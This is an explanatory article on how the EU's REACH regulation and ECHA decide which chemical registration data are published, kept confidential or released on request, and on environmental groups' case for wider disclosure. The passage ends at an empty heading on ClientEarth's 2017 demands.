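# Public disclosure and confidentiality of REACH chemical registration data

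## What a REACH registration contains and who can see it

REACH (registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals) is the European Union's main chemicals law, formally *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006). Companies that make or import chemicals in the EU have to gather data on the chemicals' hazards and uses and send it to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). ECHA publishes much of this material on a free website. Companies can keep some of it off the site by persuading ECHA that publication might hurt them commercially, and ECHA releases some of the rest only on request. The full laboratory reports behind the test data normally stay with the companies that paid for them. Environmental groups and the chemical industry have fought over how much should be public, in some cases before the EU's courts.

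Any company that makes a substance in the EU or imports it, in quantities of one tonne a year or more, must register it with ECHA. Without a registration, the company may not make or sell the substance. This ban is in Article 5, which is headed "No data, no market". The threshold applies to each company separately, so ten importers that each bring in 900 kilograms a year would not have to register. A company that registers is called a registrant. A manufacturer outside the EU can appoint an "only representative" inside it, who then takes on the importers' duties.

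REACH, in the European Union's consolidated text of September 2025, does not require registration of polymers (the long-chain molecules that make up plastics), waste, radioactive substances, or substances to the extent that they are used in medicines or food. A polymer maker may still have to register the smaller molecules it uses to build the polymer if nobody further up the supply chain has done so.

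Article 1 of REACH makes industry responsible for ensuring that its substances do not harm people or the environment. The hazard data in ECHA's database are therefore the companies' own accounts of tests that they commissioned, bought access to or found in the literature.

### The parts of a dossier

A registrant submits its registration to ECHA as a structured electronic file called the registration dossier. Under Article 10, the registrant must give its identity and contact details, the substance's identity and composition, the quantities it makes or imports, and every use it has identified. The dossier also contains the substance's classification and labelling (the hazard categories and warnings that apply to it), guidance on safe use, and summaries of tests on its physical properties, toxicity to people and effects on the environment.

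The amount of test data required grows with tonnage. Registrants at one tonne a year must submit the tests in Annex VII of the regulation, although for some long-established substances without warning signs they need to submit only the physical and chemical properties. At 10 tonnes, they must also submit the tests in Annex VIII. From 100 tonnes, they must also propose how to meet the requirements of Annex IX, and from 1,000 tonnes, those of Annex X. These requirements include long animal studies, and ECHA decides on each proposal before testing starts.

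At 10 tonnes a year or more, the registration must also include a chemical safety report. The registrant assesses the hazards to human health and the environment, physical hazards such as flammability, and whether the substance persists and builds up in living things. If the substance is hazardous in one of the ways listed in Article 14, the registrant must also estimate how much of it people and the environment will be exposed to in each use, and whether precautions keep the risk under control. The report therefore contains much of the reasoning that connects the test results to a judgement of safety.

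Companies that register the same substance normally file together. A lead registrant submits the classification and study summaries for the group, while each member separately submits its own identity and information on manufacture and use. A member may file its study data alone if joint filing would reveal commercially sensitive information to competitors and probably cause it substantial damage.

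The dossier can also include a confidentiality claim, in which the registrant names the information it wants kept off the internet and explains why publication could harm its own or someone else's commercial interests.

### One toxicity test in three forms

In a repeated-dose toxicity test, a laboratory gives animals, usually rats, a substance daily for weeks or months and looks for damage. The laboratory then writes a full study report, which Article 3(27) of REACH defines as "a complete and comprehensive description of the activity performed to generate the information". The company or consortium that paid for the test normally keeps the report. Registrants who rely on the test must lawfully possess the report or have permission to refer to it, but Article 10 does not require them to send it to ECHA.

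ECHA receives study summaries, of which REACH defines two kinds. A robust study summary, under Article 3(28), is a detailed summary of the aims, methods, results and conclusions of the full report. It must contain enough detail for readers to assess the study for themselves, with as little need as possible to turn to the full report. A toxicologist should therefore be able to judge from it whether the laboratory ran the experiment properly and whether the conclusions follow. A plain study summary, under Article 3(29), covers the same four headings but need only allow "an assessment of the relevance of the study", so it should at least show whether the experiment bears on the question.

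The third form is the study result. Article 3 does not define it, so ECHA has had to decide which fields of the electronic record count as results. According to ECHA's manual for companies, *Dissemination and Confidentiality under the REACH Regulation* (2024), they include the type of effect tested for, the test guideline, the year, the findings and any remarks on them. If ECHA agreed to a registrant's request to withhold the summary of a rat study, the public could still learn that the rats had shown no adverse effect at, say, 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, but most of the account of how the laboratory reached that figure would be missing.

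Registrants use such figures to calculate a derived no-effect level, the exposure that people should not exceed. They divide a dose from the animal study by an assessment factor, which allows for uncertainties such as differences between rats and people. With the invented figure above and a factor of 100, the level would be 1 milligram per kilogram a day. ECHA publishes the level and the assessment factors but not the registrant's justification for the individual level, so an outsider can often repeat the calculation without seeing the argument for the assessment factor.

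Even a published robust study summary may not fully identify its source. *Transparency of chemical risk assessment data under REACH* (2016) examined the records on repeated-dose toxicity for 60 substances as they stood on ECHA's website in September 2015. The records contained 523 references to underlying sources, of which 328 had a missing or incomplete author, title or place of publication. Of those 328, 284 were study reports or company data. ECHA's rules explain most of these gaps. The agency never publishes the name of the testing laboratory, the report number or the sponsor, and for company reports it also withholds the author and title. A reader can therefore have several pages of detail about an experiment but not know the title of the report to request.

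### Three legal layers

*ClientEarth v European Chemicals Agency (ECHA)* (2015), a General Court judgment on a refused request for registration data, reproduces recital 117 of the REACH preamble, which sets out the purpose of publication. Under the recital, people should have access to information about chemicals to which they may be exposed, so that they can make "informed decisions about their use of chemicals". They are to get it through "free and easy access to basic data" in ECHA's database. The word "basic" implies less than the whole dossier, and the operative articles divide the information into layers.

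Article 119(1) of the European Union's REACH regulation lists the information that ECHA must publish in every case. It includes the substance's classification and labelling, its physical and chemical data, data on what happens to it in the environment, and the result of each toxicity study. It also includes the derived no-effect levels, the predicted no-effect concentrations for the environment, and the guidance on safe use. ECHA disregards any company's request to keep this information confidential.

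Under Article 119(2), ECHA also publishes study summaries, robust study summaries, trade names, the total tonnage band, the identity of certain dangerous impurities, and any other information in the safety data sheet, the document in which suppliers tell their professional customers about hazards and handling. ECHA withholds an item only if the registrant submits a justification for why publication is "potentially harmful" to the commercial interests of the registrant or another party concerned, and ECHA accepts it as valid.

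Article 118 governs the remainder of what ECHA holds, which it releases only on request. For four kinds of information the law presumes that disclosure would harm commercial interests:

- the full composition of a mixture
- the precise use of a substance
- the precise tonnage
- the links between a manufacturer or importer and its customers

This information is presumed confidential, whereas information covered by Article 119(2) is published if the company does not request confidentiality. The presumption applies only "normally", and the courts have had to work out its limits. ECHA may set it aside when urgent action is essential to protect health, safety or the environment.

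Which layer an item falls into can depend on interpretation. In the first years of REACH, the public could not see which companies had registered which chemicals. ECHA (2011) then announced that it would publish registrants' names, after the European Commission's services had concluded that a name counts as safety data sheet information and so comes under Article 119(2). The Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group, pointed out that the public still could not look this up in April 2012 (EDF, 2012).

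ECHA publishes the name of any substance on EINECS, the EU's inventory of chemicals already on the market in the 1970s and early 1980s. For other hazardous substances, it publishes the IUPAC name, a systematic name that describes the chemical's structure. A company can claim confidentiality for that name for six years if the substance is new. It can also claim confidentiality if the substance is used only in research or as an intermediate, a chemical consumed in making another. If the substance is neither hazardous nor on EINECS, the company chooses whether the name is published.

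REACH presumes that disclosing the exact tonnage would cause harm, but the total tonnage band for a substance is public unless registrants successfully claim confidentiality for it. In one of ECHA's worked examples, the registrants of a substance together make or import 57,782 tonnes, and the website shows a band of 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes. If 50,000 of those tonnes are exported directly, the band drops to 1,000 to 10,000. ECHA excludes from the total any dossier whose registrant has requested confidentiality for its tonnage, so the published band can understate the true quantity. If every registrant with a full registration has requested it, the site shows only that the tonnage data are confidential.

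| Information | Legal place | Public access |
|---|---|---|
| Company name and address | Article 119(2)(d) | Published unless ECHA accepts a claim |
| EINECS name | Article 119(1)(b) | Always published |
| IUPAC name of a hazardous substance | Article 119(1)(a); 119(2)(f) and (g) | Published; claims possible for new substances, intermediates and research uses |
| Full composition of a mixture | Article 118(2)(a) | On request, harm presumed |
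| Total tonnage band | Article 119(2)(b) | Published unless ECHA accepts a claim |
| Exact tonnage | Article 118(2)(c) | On request, harm presumed |
| Uses in the safety data sheet | Article 119(2)(d) | Published unless ECHA accepts a claim |
| Precise use | Article 118(2)(b) | On request, harm presumed |
| Study results | Article 119(1)(d) and (e) | Always published |
| Study summaries and robust study summaries | Article 119(2)(c) | Published unless ECHA accepts a claim |
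| Chemical safety report | Article 118(1) | On request |
| Full study report | On neither list in Article 119 | On request, if ECHA holds a copy |

### Requests for documents, and what authorities see

Article 118 applies Regulation 1049/2001, a general EU law on access to documents. Any EU citizen, and any person or organisation based in a member state, can ask for documents that an EU body holds, including those it received from companies. The body must refuse if disclosure would undermine someone's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. If only part of a document is sensitive, the body must release the rest. It must answer within 15 working days. An applicant who is refused all or part of a document can ask the body to reconsider, and after a second refusal can go to court or complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration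 in EU bodies.

The right covers only documents that the body holds, so it does not extend to a full study report that the registrant never sent to ECHA, however strong the public interest in reading it.

The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on environmental information, public participation and access to justice, underlies this regulation. It obliges public authorities to supply environmental information to anyone who asks, without requiring a reason. They may refuse in order to protect commercial confidentiality or intellectual property, but they must interpret those grounds narrowly and take account of the public interest in disclosure. They cannot use commercial confidentiality to withhold information on emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment. The convention's definition of environmental information expressly includes "substances", so much of a REACH dossier can fall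 within it.

Public authorities see far more than the public does. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2455* (2025) requires ECHA to run a common platform for chemicals data from many EU laws. The Commission, the EU agencies concerned and the national authorities will have access to all the data on it, including confidential data. The public will see what the original law makes public, so REACH's levels of public access will stay the same. The right to request documents will also remain.

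From 2 November 2027, the same regulation requires companies and laboratories to notify ECHA of the safety studies they commission or carry out for regulatory purposes under the chemicals laws it covers. They must give the chemical, the title and scope of the study, and the planned dates. This does not require them to submit the full reports, but regulators will be able to compare the studies that companies started with the summaries they later submit in their dossiers.

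## How ECHA decides what to publish

ECHA uses a filtering tool to prepare the public version of each registration dossier. Companies write their dossiers in IUCLID, database software that has a separate field for each piece of information, and the tool applies a rule to every field. Depending on the rule, ECHA's website shows the content unchanged, shows it in modified form or omits it. Some rules depend on confidentiality flags, which companies set on information they want withheld, and on what the company has entered in other fields.

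The tool runs once a submission has passed ECHA's completeness check and the company has paid its fees. It produces a set of web pages laid out like the original dossier. If an item is missing, the page should show whether the company left the field empty or ECHA removed the content, and why. ECHA's manual makes an exception for uses. The public version doesn't show that a company has claimed confidentiality for a use, because sometimes the use's existence is itself confidential.

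The tool takes no account of what the text means. If ECHA has agreed to keep a company's name confidential but an employee then types it into the guidance on safe use, the name will appear on the internet, because ECHA publishes that guidance in full. IUCLID has a preview function that lets companies catch such mistakes before they submit. It also has fields for information meant only for the authorities, including one where a company can name the suppliers of its laboratory animals and cages.

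An accepted confidentiality claim protects one item in one dossier. ECHA may still publish the same information if it appears in another field or in another company's dossier for the substance. Companies that register together therefore have to coordinate their claims. Each of them must claim confidentiality for the substance's name, because the name is in every dossier, but only the lead registrant needs to claim it for a study summary that it submitted for the group. A company must also repeat its claims whenever it updates its dossier, because the new version replaces the old one on the website and information may become public if the company omits a claim.

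Before REACH, companies had to notify the authorities of new chemicals under a 1967 directive, and those notifications now count as registrations. ECHA publishes less from them than from other registrations, partly because some information that is public under REACH was not public by default under the directive. ECHA applies its normal filter to later updates once the quantity reaches the next tonnage threshold, or once the company proposes a test on which ECHA must consult the public.

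### Sorting study records into results and summaries

Study results are always public, but a company can ask ECHA to withhold study summaries. REACH does not define "study result", so ECHA had to decide field by field where the result ended and the summary began. ECHA explained its method during an inquiry into a company's complaint, and the European Ombudsman (2013) set out that explanation in the decision closing the case.

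The study records in ECHA's system had more than 6,200 fields. ECHA classed 2,502 of them (about 40%) as results and 1,738 (about 28%) as parts of a study summary or robust study summary. It placed the other 1,966 (about 32%) outside Article 119, so it has no duty to publish them on its website. These percentages don't measure how much information is in each group, because one field may hold a single number while another holds several pages on how the laboratory ran the experiment.

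ECHA used four main criteria:

- the definitions of a study summary and a robust study summary in REACH
- the kind of information in the field, with numerical values pointing towards a result and detailed descriptions of methods and conclusions towards a summary
- whether companies could predict the outcome, for example because the field had the word "result" in its title
- whether the public needed the information to understand the numbers

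ECHA started from the legal definitions. A summary covers more than results, so ECHA inferred that a result on its own must be narrower than a summary.

In the invented rat study from the previous section, the highest dose without adverse effects was 100 milligrams per kilogram a day. This dose is a numerical value, so it counts as a result. A detailed account of how the laboratory prepared the doses and examined the animals belongs to the summary because it describes the method.

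The test guideline is harder to classify. It identifies the standard protocol that the laboratory followed, which is information about method, but ECHA publishes it as part of the result. The fourth criterion gives a reason for this. Readers need to know which test the laboratory ran to judge the result, because a dose that caused no harm over 28 days is weaker evidence of safety than one that caused no harm over 90 days.

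| Information in the rat study record | No confidentiality claim | ECHA accepts a claim on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Type of effect, guideline, year | Public | Public |
| Highest dose without adverse effects, remarks on results | Public | Public |
| Identity of the material tested | Public, unless a claim covers the substance's identity | Withheld |
| Detailed description of the method | Public | Withheld |
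| "Overall remarks" field | Withheld | Withheld |
| Name of the laboratory, report number | Withheld | Withheld |

A dossier also contains summaries that bring together several studies of the same kind of effect. Even if the company has flagged a summary as confidential, ECHA always publishes some of the reasoning in it, including the description of the key information, the analysis of how the substance causes its effects, and the company's reasons for classifying the substance as hazardous or not.

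The criteria can conflict because the legal definitions support a narrow reading of "result", but the public needs a broader one to understand the numbers. In July 2009 ECHA took advice on how broadly to interpret the term at a meeting with industry, environmental and other non-governmental organisations, trade unions, the European Commission, the European Parliament and the OECD, whose templates the study records follow. From the end of April 2010, ECHA's manuals explained the rules for each field.

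The Ombudsman found ECHA's approach reasonable. She noted that the EU's Court of Justice had not yet examined the distinction between the two lists in Article 119, and that ECHA was entitled to develop its own interpretation in the meantime. Her decision does not bind the courts, so a judge could still distinguish results from summaries differently.

### What a company must submit and pay

Suppose the company behind the rat study wants to keep the summary off the website. It opens the study record in IUCLID, sets the flag to "CBI" (confidential business information), and writes a justification beside it. ECHA's submission system will not accept the dossier if the justification box is empty.

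In its justification, the company must declare that, as far as it knows, the information is not public. It must describe its commercial interest in secrecy and the measures it takes to keep the information secret. It must also explain what harm publication could cause and how. ECHA suggests two or three sentences on each required element and a page at most for the whole justification, but will not accept a bare statement that the information is a business secret.

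*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2067* sets the current fees, which have applied since November 2025. It raised the standard fees by 19.5% to reflect inflation from 2021 to 2023 and exempted small and medium-sized companies from the rise. The table gives the fee for an individual registration, followed in brackets by the lower fee for each company in a joint registration.

| Item claimed as confidential | Standard fee | Medium company | Small company | Micro company |
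|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each study summary or robust study summary | €5,846 (€4,384) | €3,180 (€2,385) | €1,712 (€1,284) | €245 (€183) |
| Purity, or identity of hazardous impurities and additives | €5,846 (€4,384) | €3,180 (€2,385) | €1,712 (€1,284) | €245 (€183) |
| Information in the safety data sheet | €3,897 (€2,923) | €2,120 (€1,590) | €1,141 (€856) | €163 (€122) |
| Tonnage band | €1,949 (€1,461) | €1,060 (€795) | €571 (€428) | €82 (€61) |
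| Trade names | €1,949 (€1,461) | €1,060 (€795) | €571 (€428) | €82 (€61) |
| IUPAC name | €1,949 (€1,461) | €1,060 (€795) | €571 (€428) | €82 (€61) |

A large company that registers alone pays €5,846 to withhold one study summary, slightly more than the €5,585 standard fee for registering 10 to 100 tonnes of a substance. ECHA charges for each summary separately, so withholding ten would cost €58,460, which is more than the €40,270 fee for registering over 1,000 tonnes. A micro company in a joint registration would pay €1,830 for ten.

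For safety data sheet information, unlike for studies, a company pays a single fee however many flags it sets, so it can claim confidentiality for its name, its registration number and all its uses for €3,897. The fees therefore discourage companies from withholding many studies much more than from withholding many uses.

A company pays no fee to withhold the name of a substance that is neither hazardous nor on EINECS, the inventory of older chemicals. It also does not pay again for an existing confidentiality claim when it updates a dossier. Companies that notified new chemicals before REACH keep the confidentiality that authorities granted them, free of charge, but ECHA checks whether the information has since become public.

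At present, a company declares its own size when it submits a dossier, and ECHA checks the declaration afterwards. From 5 February 2027, a company that wants the reduced fees will have to apply for recognition as a small or medium-sized enterprise at least two months before submitting its dossier. ECHA's decision will normally be valid for three years.

### How ECHA judges a claim

ECHA assesses every confidentiality claim on information listed in Article 119(2). This assessment is separate from its checks on whether the dossier contains the data REACH requires, so accepting a claim does not mean that ECHA has found the underlying study adequate.

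When a company claims confidentiality, ECHA first checks which part of the law covers the information. It does not consider the claim further if the information is always public. If the information is on neither list in Article 119, ECHA withholds it without assessing the company's reasons.

For information covered by Article 119(2), ECHA then checks whether the claim meets the conditions for that kind of item. For example, a company can withhold the IUPAC name of a hazardous substance on the ground that the substance is just an intermediate only if the dossier shows no other kind of use. ECHA also searches a list of public chemical databases to see whether the information is already available.

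If the claim passes these checks, ECHA considers whether the company has shown a commercial interest worth protecting, and then whether it has explained how publication could harm that interest. After an initial assessment, ECHA tells the company about any defects, and the company can resubmit the dossier once with a better justification. ECHA then makes its final assessment, during which it may contact the company informally to clarify a point.

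The company would have a stronger case for keeping the summary of the rat study confidential if the study cost a lot relative to the company's turnover, or if publication would clearly conflict with someone's intellectual property rights. Its case would be weaker if the study had already appeared in print, if a company had submitted it in a registration at least 12 years ago, or if the dossier proposed a new test for the same effect, which would require ECHA to consult the public.

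ECHA also considers how much readers need the summary to interpret the result. The more they need it, the weaker the case for keeping it confidential. Article 119(2) mentions only potential harm to commercial interests. By also considering the summary's relevance, ECHA gives some weight to the public's interest in the evidence, even when a company can point to a commercial interest.

For other items, ECHA mostly considers what competitors could learn. The impurities in a substance may reveal how a company makes it. A tonnage band can show competitors how large a market is, so a company has a stronger case for withholding it if it has only one or two competitors or if the band is narrow, such as 1 to 10 tonnes. When a substance has many registrants, competitors can learn little about any one of them from the total. A company has a stronger case for withholding its name if it makes the substance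 for another firm and does not supply it directly. Trade names are usually public already, so a company must show that the name, combined with other information on the website, would reveal something damaging.

ECHA searches for public sources but otherwise relies on the company's written justification, and it tells companies not to submit a market study. It therefore mainly checks whether the company has described how publication could plausibly cause harm. This check can reject claims that give no reasons or that concern public information, but it is less suited to detecting when a company exaggerates a plausible harm.

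If ECHA rejects all or part of a claim, the company has two months to request an internal review, and ECHA must decide within a further two months. A company that still disagrees can bring a case before the General Court or, where appropriate, complain to the Ombudsman. The information stays off the website while the company can still request a review and during the review itself.

Accepted confidentiality claims normally last indefinitely unless the company asked for an end date, but protection for the name of a new hazardous substance ends six years after ECHA assigned the registration number. Any claim can also lose its effect early if another company submits the same information without asking for confidentiality. ECHA warns companies in its manual that it cannot notify them when this happens.

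### Public names for confidential substances

A company that wants to withhold a hazardous substance's IUPAC name must supply a substitute, called a public name, which leaves out part of the molecule's structure. ECHA wants this name to disclose as much of the structure as possible without giving away trade secrets.

ECHA gives several examples using substances whose identities are already public. One is a fluorine compound whose name ends in "hexane", meaning the molecule is built on a chain of six carbon atoms. The rest of the name lists the groups of atoms attached to the chain and their numbered positions. For instance, "dodecafluoro" means twelve fluorine atoms, and the twelve numbers in front of it show which carbon atom each one is attached to. ECHA would allow the company to mask, or hide, one element of the name. The company could replace "hexane" with "alkane", which covers carbon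 chains of any length, or replace the terms that count the fluorine atoms with "polyfluoro" and "polyfluoromethyl".

Replacing only "hexane" with "alkane" would not hide much from a chemist, because the name would still show three fluorine atoms on carbon number 6. A carbon atom forms four bonds, so this one can be attached to only one other carbon atom and must be the end of a six-carbon chain. A second level of masking also removes the position numbers, giving "ethoxydodecafluoro(trifluoromethyl)alkane", from which the reader can no longer be sure of the chain's length.

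The company only has to state what it has hidden if it masks one element of the name. It must justify masking a second or third, and three is the maximum. ECHA does not allow companies to mask the metal atom in a metal-containing organic compound. It also warns against hiding part of a chemical group where the new name would suggest a different substance. For example, carboxyl groups make many organic substances acids, but if a company masked one of the group's oxygen atoms, the name would describe an alcohol.

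The public name matters because related chemicals often have similar effects, so a toxicologist who knows roughly what a molecule looks like can compare it with better-studied substances. ECHA also uses public names when it consults the public on proposed tests, to find out whether anyone already has relevant data. A laboratory with data on a similar chemical might not respond if the name is too vague.

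If ECHA accepts a confidentiality claim for an IUPAC name, it also withholds other information that would reveal the name, including the molecular formula, structural diagram, composition, and any registry number not already public through EINECS. It withholds the authors and titles of studies cited in the dossier as well, because the titles often contain the substance's name. ECHA will still show the real name on its website if another public source in its databases contains it, such as a classification notification or another company's dossier.

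### What ECHA has added to the website

ECHA added total tonnage bands to the public registration database in June 2012. That November, it published company names, following the decision it had announced in 2011.

A 2024 amendment to the EU's law on classifying and labelling chemicals similarly requires ECHA to publish the names of companies that notify it of the hazard categories they assign to their substances, unless the companies justify keeping their names confidential. Companies sometimes classify the same substance differently, and readers will be able to see which company chose the milder classification.

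ECHA has also moved its registration data to a new database, ECHA CHEM, and updated its manual for the new database in January 2024. In ECHA CHEM, it publishes each registrant's dossier separately and provides a main page for each substance. ECHA kept the old pages for registered substances online for a time but stopped updating them on 19 May 2023.

ECHA publishes company names but limits what outsiders can learn by matching them with other data. For example, the first version of ECHA CHEM left out the person responsible for a substance's safety data sheet, because that detail could connect a particular dossier to a company.

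### How often companies claim confidentiality

Companies had made about 1,750 confidentiality claims by April 2012. In 2014, ECHA's website showed the names of 6,611 registrants for a group of 356 hazardous substances, while 95 registrants, about 1.4% of the total, had withheld theirs. In 2017, confidentiality claims of any kind affected about 2% of dossiers.

These figures suggest that few companies used the procedure, but they do not measure how much information the public could not see. Companies do not need a claim to keep exact tonnages, full study reports and many study fields off ECHA's website. A single claim can also have a large effect, because when a lead registrant withholds a study summary, the public cannot see the account of evidence that every member of the group may rely on.

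The counts also do not show how many claims ECHA rejected. A low number of claims could mean that companies had little information they wanted to keep confidential, or that the fee and the need to give reasons deterred them, including some with good grounds for confidentiality.

The United States long allowed companies to claim confidentiality much more easily than REACH does. Before the country's main chemicals law, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, was reformed in 2016, companies did not have to justify most claims when they made them. The law did not require the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which administers it, to review claims routinely, and claims did not expire. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that about 95% of the notices companies filed for new chemicals contained some information claimed as confidential.

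The 2016 reform required companies to justify most confidentiality claims when they submit the information. The EPA must now review nearly all claims covering a chemical's identity (except for chemicals not yet on sale) and at least a quarter of other claims. Most claims that need a justification expire after 10 years unless the company renews them. The US rules are stricter than REACH on expiry, since ECHA protects information indefinitely by default, but the EU reviews a larger share of claims.

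The reformed US law still lets companies claim confidentiality without justification for some information, including the full composition of mixtures, specific production volumes, customers' identities and specific details of use. REACH presumes that disclosing similar information would cause commercial harm. Under both laws, then, companies have to justify confidentiality mainly for information that outsiders would use to judge a chemical's hazards.

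The large difference between 95% of US notices and 2% of EU dossiers is weak evidence about the effect of fees. The US figure covers new chemicals, whose makers have more reason to fear competitors, while many REACH registrations concern chemicals that have been on the market for decades. The two laws also require different information. The EU introduced fees, a requirement to give reasons, and full review together, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

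Comparing US claims before and after 2016 would come closer to testing the effect of requiring reasons, because the United States does not charge a separate fee for each claim. But the reform also introduced routine reviews and expiry dates, so a fall in claims would show that the changes together deterred claims, but not which change did so. Comparing similar EU companies on either side of a size threshold could isolate the effect of the fee, since a small company pays €1,712 to withhold a study summary and a micro company pays €245. Differences in the companies' products would still complicate the comparison.

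### The law in late 2026

The European Commission had planned a full revision of REACH since 2020. Its internal quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected a first version of the proposal in September 2025. On 27 April 2026, Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose the revision, as the National Law Review reported in *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026).

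The Commission instead plans to simplify the regulation by amending its annexes. The disclosure rules are in Articles 118 and 119, in the main body of the law, so changes to the annexes would not alter them but could still affect how much the public sees. The Commission may propose that companies provide more data on substances they make or import in small quantities, and ECHA would have to publish the results of any additional toxicity studies. A requirement to register polymers, which would have added a new group of substances to the database, appears to have been dropped.

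On 30 June 2026, the Council of the EU announced a provisional agreement with the Parliament on a second law, a separate regulation for ECHA. According to the National Law Review's *Council of the EU and EP Reach Provisional Agreement for Stronger ECHA* (2026), it would put the tasks ECHA has under various EU laws into one regulation, merge the agency's three budgets and set rules on conflicts of interest. None of the announced changes concerns public access to registration data or confidentiality claims. Mondaq's *Council Of The EU And EP Reach Provisional Agreement For Stronger ECHA* (2026) reported that both institutions still had to adopt the text formally and that it would enter into force 20 days after publication.

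The Council of the EU's *Regulation on the European Chemicals Agency* (2026) would also amend REACH, according to its full title. This could affect where the law places ECHA's duty to publish. Article 119 refers to Article 77, which lists the agency's tasks, including maintaining the database. The new regulation is meant to gather such tasks in one place. Moving that provision would require a new cross-reference in Article 119, but would not in itself change what companies can keep confidential.

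## The case for publishing as much as possible

Environmental groups think ECHA could publish much more under Articles 118 and 119 as they stand. ClientEarth, an environmental law organisation, makes the most detailed case for this in *10 years in* (2017), a review of ECHA's transparency. It accepts that companies may keep some data confidential, but only where they can show a specific and real need. ChemSec (the International Chemical Secretariat), the European Environmental Bureau and the Environmental Defense Fund have made similar demands.

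These groups argue that people have a right to know what they are exposed to, that publication lets outsiders check what companies write about their own products, and that it lets customers and investors push companies away from hazardous substances. The three arguments support publishing different information, and different evidence would count against each.

### The right to know

ClientEarth bases an argument for disclosure on the Aarhus Convention, which says people need access to information to assert their right to live in a healthy environment. On this view, people do not have to show that they would do anything useful with the data. Tatiana Santos of the European Environmental Bureau said in EEB's *Named* (2019), "We have a right to know if chemicals are safe or not."

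ClientEarth has argued hardest for publication in the case of substances of very high concern, such as those that cause cancer or that persist and build up in living things. Companies need an authorisation to keep using the most tightly controlled of these substances. Customers of an authorised supplier can rely on its authorisation, but must notify ECHA that they are using the substance. In its *Comments on ECHA's position paper related to Downstream User notifications (Article 66)* (2018), ClientEarth argued that ECHA should always publish the addresses of the sites where these customers use the substance, because EU law puts the public's interest in information on emissions above commercial interests. It added that ECHA would save work by publishing whatever it would have to release on request anyway.

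ClientEarth also wants the quantity used at each site published. Its 2017 review cites the case of HBCDD, a flame retardant in building insulation. ECHA's risk assessment committee estimated that using 32,000 tonnes over four years would release 5.17 tonnes into the environment, or 0.016%. ClientEarth argued that residents would know precisely how much they were exposed to if these figures were broken down by site.

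To judge a plant's emissions, residents would need to know how the substance escapes as well as how much of it the plant uses. If 0.016% escapes, a plant using 1,000 tonnes would account for about 160 kilograms of emissions. But the committee expected 3.2 of the 5.17 tonnes of total emissions to escape decades later, when people demolished the buildings and disposed of the insulation. By the same proportion, only about 60 of the 160 kilograms would escape in earlier stages, and only some of those stages take place at the plant.

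Consumers have a similar difficulty, because a registration dossier describes a substance, not the products that contain it. Companies must separately notify ECHA of some products that contain substances of very high concern. By the end of 2015 they had sent 359 notifications covering 38 substances, but ECHA published only broad categories such as "decoration articles", without naming the product or the company. In *A ray of sunlight up ahead* (2012), Allison Tracy of the Environmental Defense Fund noted repeated complaints that the dossiers did not tell consumers what they wanted to know.

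People could have a right to know even if few of them read the dossiers. A stronger objection to publishing more would be evidence that those who do read them can judge their own exposure no better than before. They would still have the right, but product labels or local emissions data might serve it better than more dossier data.

### Outside scrutiny

ClientEarth's best evidence that outside scrutiny is needed is ECHA's record of checking dossiers. ECHA has to confirm that a dossier is complete before it issues a registration number, but for years it relied on software that checked only whether each required field contained text. ClientEarth pointed out that a company could pass by typing meaningless strings of letters, and that ECHA gave companies a tool to test their dossiers beforehand. In March 2016 ECHA's Board of Appeal, which decides independently of the rest of the agency, found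 that relying on this software check breached ECHA's duties. ECHA then said it would re-examine its past decisions, with staff checking dossiers by hand where necessary, but it did not disclose which registrations had failed.

A human reader would have spotted a meaningless string at once if it was in a field that ECHA published. But ClientEarth did not report how many companies had submitted such text, so although the episode shows that ECHA's check was weak, it is unclear how much outsiders would have found.

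A German case better shows what outsiders can do. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment examined 1,814 substances that companies had registered in large quantities by March 2014, and judged 940 of them non-compliant. BUND, a German environmental group, obtained the list through a freedom of information request and tried to find out which dossiers still had gaps in 2019. It could do so for only 41 dossiers, which the lead registrants had not updated since 2014. For most of the others, it could not see who the lead registrant was or what an update had changed.

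The EEB concluded that the 654 companies in those 41 dossiers were breaking the law, and blamed secrecy for how few dossiers BUND could check. But government scientists had found the gaps, and BUND publicised them and showed that some companies had done nothing since. The institute's final study, published in 2018, contained no pass or fail verdicts and classed an average of 37% of the required tests as too complex to judge, so the list of 654 companies is less certain than the EEB's headline suggests.

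To judge the science, which BUND did not do, toxicologists need to trace each summary to its source, but a 2016 study of 60 substances found that most of the references were incomplete.

The argument for outside scrutiny would be weaker if outsiders rarely found mistakes that ECHA had missed, if companies left those mistakes uncorrected, or if companies responded to publication by writing vaguer summaries. Researchers could test the last possibility by comparing summaries that companies wrote for publication with summaries that they expected ECHA to withhold.

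### Market pressure

Investors and customers can act on a hazard even if the company is obeying the law. The General Court upheld ECHA's refusal to release the exact tonnages of 356 hazardous substances. ChemSec's director, Anne-Sofie Andersson, said the ruling would make it harder for investors in chemical companies to make informed decisions, according to IEMA, a professional body for environmental managers. ClientEarth's lawyer Vito Buonsante said in EU Reporter's *EU judges side with chemicals agency over toxics secrecy* that the group needed the figures "to hold industry to account" and "to push safer alternatives".

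The total tonnage of a substance is not much use to investors. An investor who knows that Europe uses 50,000 tonnes of a hazardous solvent cannot tell whether the solvent accounts for most of a company's business or almost none of it. ClientEarth argues that figures for each company would let investors estimate the financial risk and sell their shares if it was too high.

Publicity can also help companies. Tracy reported that Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade association, saw its members becoming more willing to be named in the database. She thought they might expect taking part openly to improve their reputation.

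Market pressure protects people only if companies change what they make. The argument would be weaker if companies kept producing the same quantities after ECHA named them, or switched to similar but less thoroughly tested chemicals. ECHA began publishing registrants' names in November 2012, so it could compare how the tonnages of hazardous and less hazardous substances changed afterwards. Outsiders can't make this comparison company by company because they don't have the tonnages.

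In 2017, ClientEarth called for ECHA to name the companies behind each hazard classification, predicting that public pressure would make companies classify more carefully. ECHA has since announced that the names will appear from July 2026, as Landbell Group's *What's happening?* (2025) reported. If ClientEarth is right, companies' classifications of the same substance should start to converge.

### What ClientEarth asked for in 2017

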